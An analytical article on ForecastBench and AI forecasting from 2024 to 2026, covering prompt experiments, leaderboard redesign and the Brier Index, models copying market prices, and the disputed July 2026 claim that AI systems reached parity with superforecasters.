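None of the improvements was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tried. (They appear to have applied this correction twice, but applying it once gives the same conclusion.) The last two instructions in the table made scores significantly worse. Both also made the models' forecasts more confident, evidently without justification. With the Bayesian prompt, the forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control.

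Written reasoning may still help despite these results, because the study could not reliably detect an effect much smaller than 0.011, and the scratchpad's gain for Claude on ordinary dataset questions had been only 0.007. The control prompt also allowed reasoning, and its 2,000-token limit left plenty of room for it, whereas ForecastBench's zero-shot prompt allowed only a number. The study does show that rewording a prompt is unlikely to improve forecasts much. In a second experiment, the researchers combined their more promising instructions, added prompts from other sources, and included o1 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. Again, no prompt produced a robust improvement.

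Metaculus used software to search for better prompts. The software started with the prompt from the company's own forecasting bots, generated 25 alternatives, and tested them on 112 open questions with recent news supplied. It then altered and combined the five best to produce the next batch, and repeated this until it had tried 100 prompts. Finally, it tested the top prompts on 230 other questions. Scores measured agreement with the Metaculus crowd, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and matching the crowd exactly would have earned 38.8.

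| Model | Original prompt | Best optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The smallest model gained most, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, gained nothing. Prompts did help some reasoning models, however. Those optimised for GPT-4.1 also helped o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but they hurt Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode switched off. Metaculus tentatively suggested that a prompt transfers best between models from the same company.

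Even the gain for GPT-4.1 did not carry over to a live tournament in autumn 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the optimised prompt earned an average of 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, against 4.71 for the original. It suggests possible causes, including outdated crowd forecasts and an unrepresentative set of questions. ForecastBench similarly uses crowd forecasts to score market questions provisionally, so a prompt that looks better while questions are open may not look better once they close.

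Reasoning models also change what ForecastBench's comparison between the zero-shot and scratchpad prompts measures. In 2024, the zero-shot prompt prevented a model from working through a question before answering. A reasoning model reasons before answering even when the prompt asks only for a number. For such a model, the comparison tests only whether the scratchpad's seven steps are better than the model's own approach, and the results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 give little reason to expect that they are. Similar scores under the two prompts would not show that reasoning no longer matters, because the model reasons under both.

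## Separate leaderboards and copied market prices, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute relaunched ForecastBench with fewer prompting conditions and two leaderboards. In its own runs, the institute now used only the zero-shot or scratchpad prompt, without news. A new round opened every two weeks, with 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions.

The Baseline leaderboard ranks models that forecast without tools, fine-tuning, scaffolding (extra software around the model) or market forecasts. The Tournament leaderboard allows any method, is open to outside teams, and includes the freeze value in its question sets. Under the rules in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), outside teams still have 24 hours to answer and may give their models any information, including the live market price.

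Bastani and colleagues announced the redesign without giving a date or specific reason for ending the news condition. Their general argument for constant, simple prompts probably applies, since a news search can get better or worse while the model stays the same. The institute also had little reason to keep paying for the news condition after the 2024 result, in which news did not improve scores.

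### Difficulty adjustment and the Brier Index

In the first round everyone answered the same questions, so the institute could compare average Brier scores directly. That stopped working as new models arrived. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters. The institute therefore began to adjust each score for the difficulty of the question:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

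On the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of its market price on the due date. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% on a question with a market price of 5%, another gives 20% on a question with a market price of 29%, and neither event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.0100 and 0.0400, so the first forecaster looks better. Subtracting the market prices' scores, 0.0025 and 0.0841, gives 0.0075 and −0.0441. The ranking reverses because only the second forecaster beat the market price.

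For dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast, the institute uses a two-way fixed-effects model. It treats each score as the sum of a term for the forecaster and a term for the question, and estimates all the terms together. A chain of models that answered overlapping sets of questions connects the superforecasters to the newest entries. On market questions the crowd provides the connection, so the comparison assumes that beating the crowd was as hard in 2024 as it is in 2026, which simulations can't confirm. The institute did test the method's rankings in simulations. According to Dominus, they had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, against 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

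Dominus also found that the Baseline leaderboard uses the fixed-effects model for market questions too. The institute said that judging Baseline models against the due-date price would be unfair because they have no tools. Market scores on the two leaderboards are therefore not directly comparable.

In March 2026 the institute adopted a new scale, the Brier Index:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

A higher index is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score of 0.086 to an index of 70.6, and the best models' 0.103 to 67.9. Someone who gives 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't would score 70.6. The index doesn't mean that the superforecasters were right 70.6% of the time.

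The post originally called the index strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that this was a mistake. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the chance is 29% can expect an index of about 59 by forecasting 29%, but 71 by forecasting 0%. The incentive to exaggerate fades over many questions because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. The correction did not affect the rankings.

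Index values from different dates are also not comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty in the formula, which rose by 37% as the pool of resolved questions got harder.

### GPT-4.5 and the price in the prompt

In the first results after the redesign, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5, the best model, had 0.101. GPT-4.5 also led the models on market questions, which was odd because the leaderboard included several newer models by then.

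Bastani and colleagues found that it had mostly copied the freeze values. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, 26 of 122 matched exactly, and the median difference was half a percentage point. The correlation alone would not prove copying, since any good forecaster will often agree with a good market, but the exact matches are much harder to explain otherwise.

Copying also hid progress. The best models' scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year when prompts included the freeze value and by 0.036 a year when they did not. A model that repeats the price can't do better than the price, however capable it becomes. (Models without the price also started from worse scores and had more room to improve, so the two rates are not a pure measure of the effect.)

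Other models share GPT-4.5's problem. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a paper on training models to search for evidence, reports that access to market prices made every model, from a small untrained one to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, converge on the crowd without reliably beating it. The researchers therefore withheld prices from their evaluations.

### How much the price is worth

The institute runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the freeze value. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Adding the freeze value improved 29 of the runs, by a median of 15.66 index points. The median index rose from 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%, to 68.1.

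Dominus then calculated the score a model would get by submitting the freeze value unchanged. On the adjusted scale, a copy of the due-date price scores the average difficulty, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The freeze value is less accurate by 0.0076, so copying it would score 0.0845, which converts to (1 − √0.0845) × 100, or 70.93. The typical run with the freeze value in its prompt scored almost three points lower than it would have by copying that value.

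*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reproduces the Tournament leaderboard of 20 April 2026. By the same method, using the average difficulty that Dominus gives for that month, copying the freeze value would have scored about 74.8.

| Entry | Dataset | Market | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 63.9 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Cassi AI | 61.5 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
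| Gemini 3 Pro, zero-shot with crowd forecast | 61.5 | 75.6 | 67.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.8 | 75.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot with crowd forecast | 61.3 | 74.5 | 67.2 |
| Foresight-32B | 61.1 | 74.9 | 67.2 |

On market questions, all the AI entries scored within about a point of the score for copying the market price. Cassi AI's system, which searches for information and combines several models, was only 0.1 points ahead overall of a single zero-shot prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When a prompt includes the market price, the rest of a system can make little difference to the score.

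Murphy ran a related test against a baseline that uses no language model. It repeats the market price on market questions and gives historical base rates on dataset questions. On questions from two rounds in autumn 2025, neither Cassi's entry nor xAI's Grok was significantly better overall than this baseline. Murphy's own system was significantly better, by 3.4 index points, but he ran it after the events, whereas the other two systems' forecasts were submitted beforehand.

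Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The adjusted scores use the newer due-date price, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. An entry that copied its freeze value exactly would therefore look worse than the market, so some of the 442 may have been no less accurate than the freeze values in their prompts.

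One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. Dominus cautions that such resemblance does not prove copying. The system might have used the freeze value, looked up a live price, or reached a similar number from the same news. Its high score and close agreement with the market do not show which it did, and outside teams do not publish their prompts.

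In August 2026 the institute told Dominus that it planned to retire the Baseline leaderboard. Dominus gives no reason, though Bastani and colleagues had warned in 2025 that models might start looking up market prices without being told to, which would make the two leaderboards less distinct. The change would leave the institute with no public ranking of models that must answer market questions without the price.

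### The parity claim of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for current information, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

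The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four were above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis, so the institute called these systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

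A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. This does not show that they are equally accurate, because a small sample can give a high p-value even when there is a real difference.

The superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions. On Dominus's figures, Cassi beat the due-date price by 0.022 Brier points on average and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. Combining the two confidence intervals gives a rough 95% range for the difference, from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. That range includes zero, but it also includes gaps larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market. To demonstrate equality, the institute would have to choose in advance the largest difference it considers negligible, then show that every difference in the range is smaller.

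The institute cautioned in the announcement that many of the confidence intervals overlapped, that results could shift as more questions resolved, and that the evidence fitted parity better than AI superiority. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, took parity to mean "statistically indistinguishable". Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and cited the announcement in November as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance".

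The institute also reported that 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions that have resolved. Such leads can disappear. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models were ahead there in March 2026, but three had dropped back by mid-April.

These results don't test the 2024 prompts. Cassi's entry differs from a scratchpad run in its models, its search, how many forecasts it combines and how it combines them. The institute published no scores for the system with one part removed, so nobody outside Cassi can tell which part produced the improvement. The result also doesn't show that a current model would match superforecasters with only the zero-shot or scratchpad prompt.

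### What better search adds

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, provides better evidence on search. In its system, ten agents research each question independently, each choosing its next search after reading the results of the last. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to resolve them. A formula then moves the final probability away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

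The researchers ran the system on the questions from ForecastBench's first round. It scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters, a difference well within chance. (The superforecasters' score is higher than the 0.096 reported earlier, apparently because these averages count every forecast equally. Weighting market and dataset questions equally would give about 0.094 for the system and 0.096 for the superforecasters.)

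This was a backtest. The system made its forecasts in 2025, when many of the outcomes were already known, so the researchers had to keep it from finding them. They estimated that 1.65% of search results contained later information. Removing every forecast their checks flagged changed the score by less than 0.001, so leaks probably did not produce the result. However, ForecastBench does not accept backtests.

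The researchers then varied the search method, leaving out the supervisor and the final formula. Without search, the score was 0.123. When a model wrote three queries at the start and received all the results at once, much as in the 2024 news condition, the score was 0.122 with one search provider and 0.117 with another. Letting the model direct its own search improved these scores to 0.118 and 0.114. Because a weak search system barely improved the score, the null result on news in 2024 probably reflects the search system used then more than the value of news.

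They also tested search and the market price together on the first round's market questions:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Search improved the score by 0.031 without the market price and by 0.028 with it. This is only a slight reduction, although Alur and colleagues, who reported these figures, concluded that access to the price strongly reduces the benefit of search. The price helped less than search, improving the score by 0.013 without search and by 0.010 with it. These differences are imprecise because they are based on only 76 forecasts.

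The price in the prompt scored 0.096 on its own, much worse than the due-date price, at 0.073. GPT-4 Turbo's zero-shot run in the 2024 results, at 0.095, had therefore roughly matched the price it was given, and much of its shortfall against the due-date price came from having older information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best overall run, at 0.107, was still worse than the price it was given. The superforecasters, at 0.074, did considerably better than the price they were given, whether through their own judgement or by looking up newer prices.

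Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, in which leaks were impossible. They withheld market prices and blocked the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that closed during the test, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is far worse than always answering 50%. The market scored 0.111, but 64 questions were too few to show that the system was better. On a larger backtest of 322 actively traded markets, the system did worse than the market, scoring 0.126 compared with 0.111.

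### Criticism of the human comparison

Good Judgment's main objection is that the institute compared human forecasts from a single exercise in July 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. *Not So Fast*, which the company published about a week after the parity claim, argues that the extrapolation linking the two becomes less reliable every month. The institute had listed the same problem among its caveats. The criticism is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead.

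It had also argued in April that dataset questions are no longer a fair comparison. The superforecasters first saw the templates in 2024, whereas developers now know the question types and data sources in advance and can build systems around them. This advantage could explain part of the AI lead on those questions, and adjusting for question difficulty would not remove it.

Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received an easier or harder mix of market questions than the AI systems. Correcting for how certain the market was on each question changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, too little to matter.

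Good Judgment also complained that the institute had not investigated whether the top systems were copying prices. Dominus's results partly answer this for Cassi, because a system that only copied could beat the due-date price by an average of 0.022 only by luck. The p-value for that lead was 0.004 without correcting for the number of entries tested. Dominus left out this correction, arguing that the institute had already named Cassi. But the institute named Cassi because of its position on this same leaderboard, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

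Good Judgment preferred a test by the *Financial Times* of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment said superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. For instance, they kept their forecast of a Federal Reserve rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. Rate decisions are a narrow set of questions, and forecasting 100% instead of 92% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by less than 0.01.

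More recent human forecasts exist outside ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This can't confirm the July claim, because the questions, people and scoring differ from ForecastBench's, but it shows the gap closing against people who forecast at the same time as the bots. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

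By early December the institute had published no results from its own autumn round with superforecasters. Its autumn plans also included revised dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. Good Judgment expects another one-off exercise to have the same weakness as the first, and has called for a continuing competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts as events unfold.
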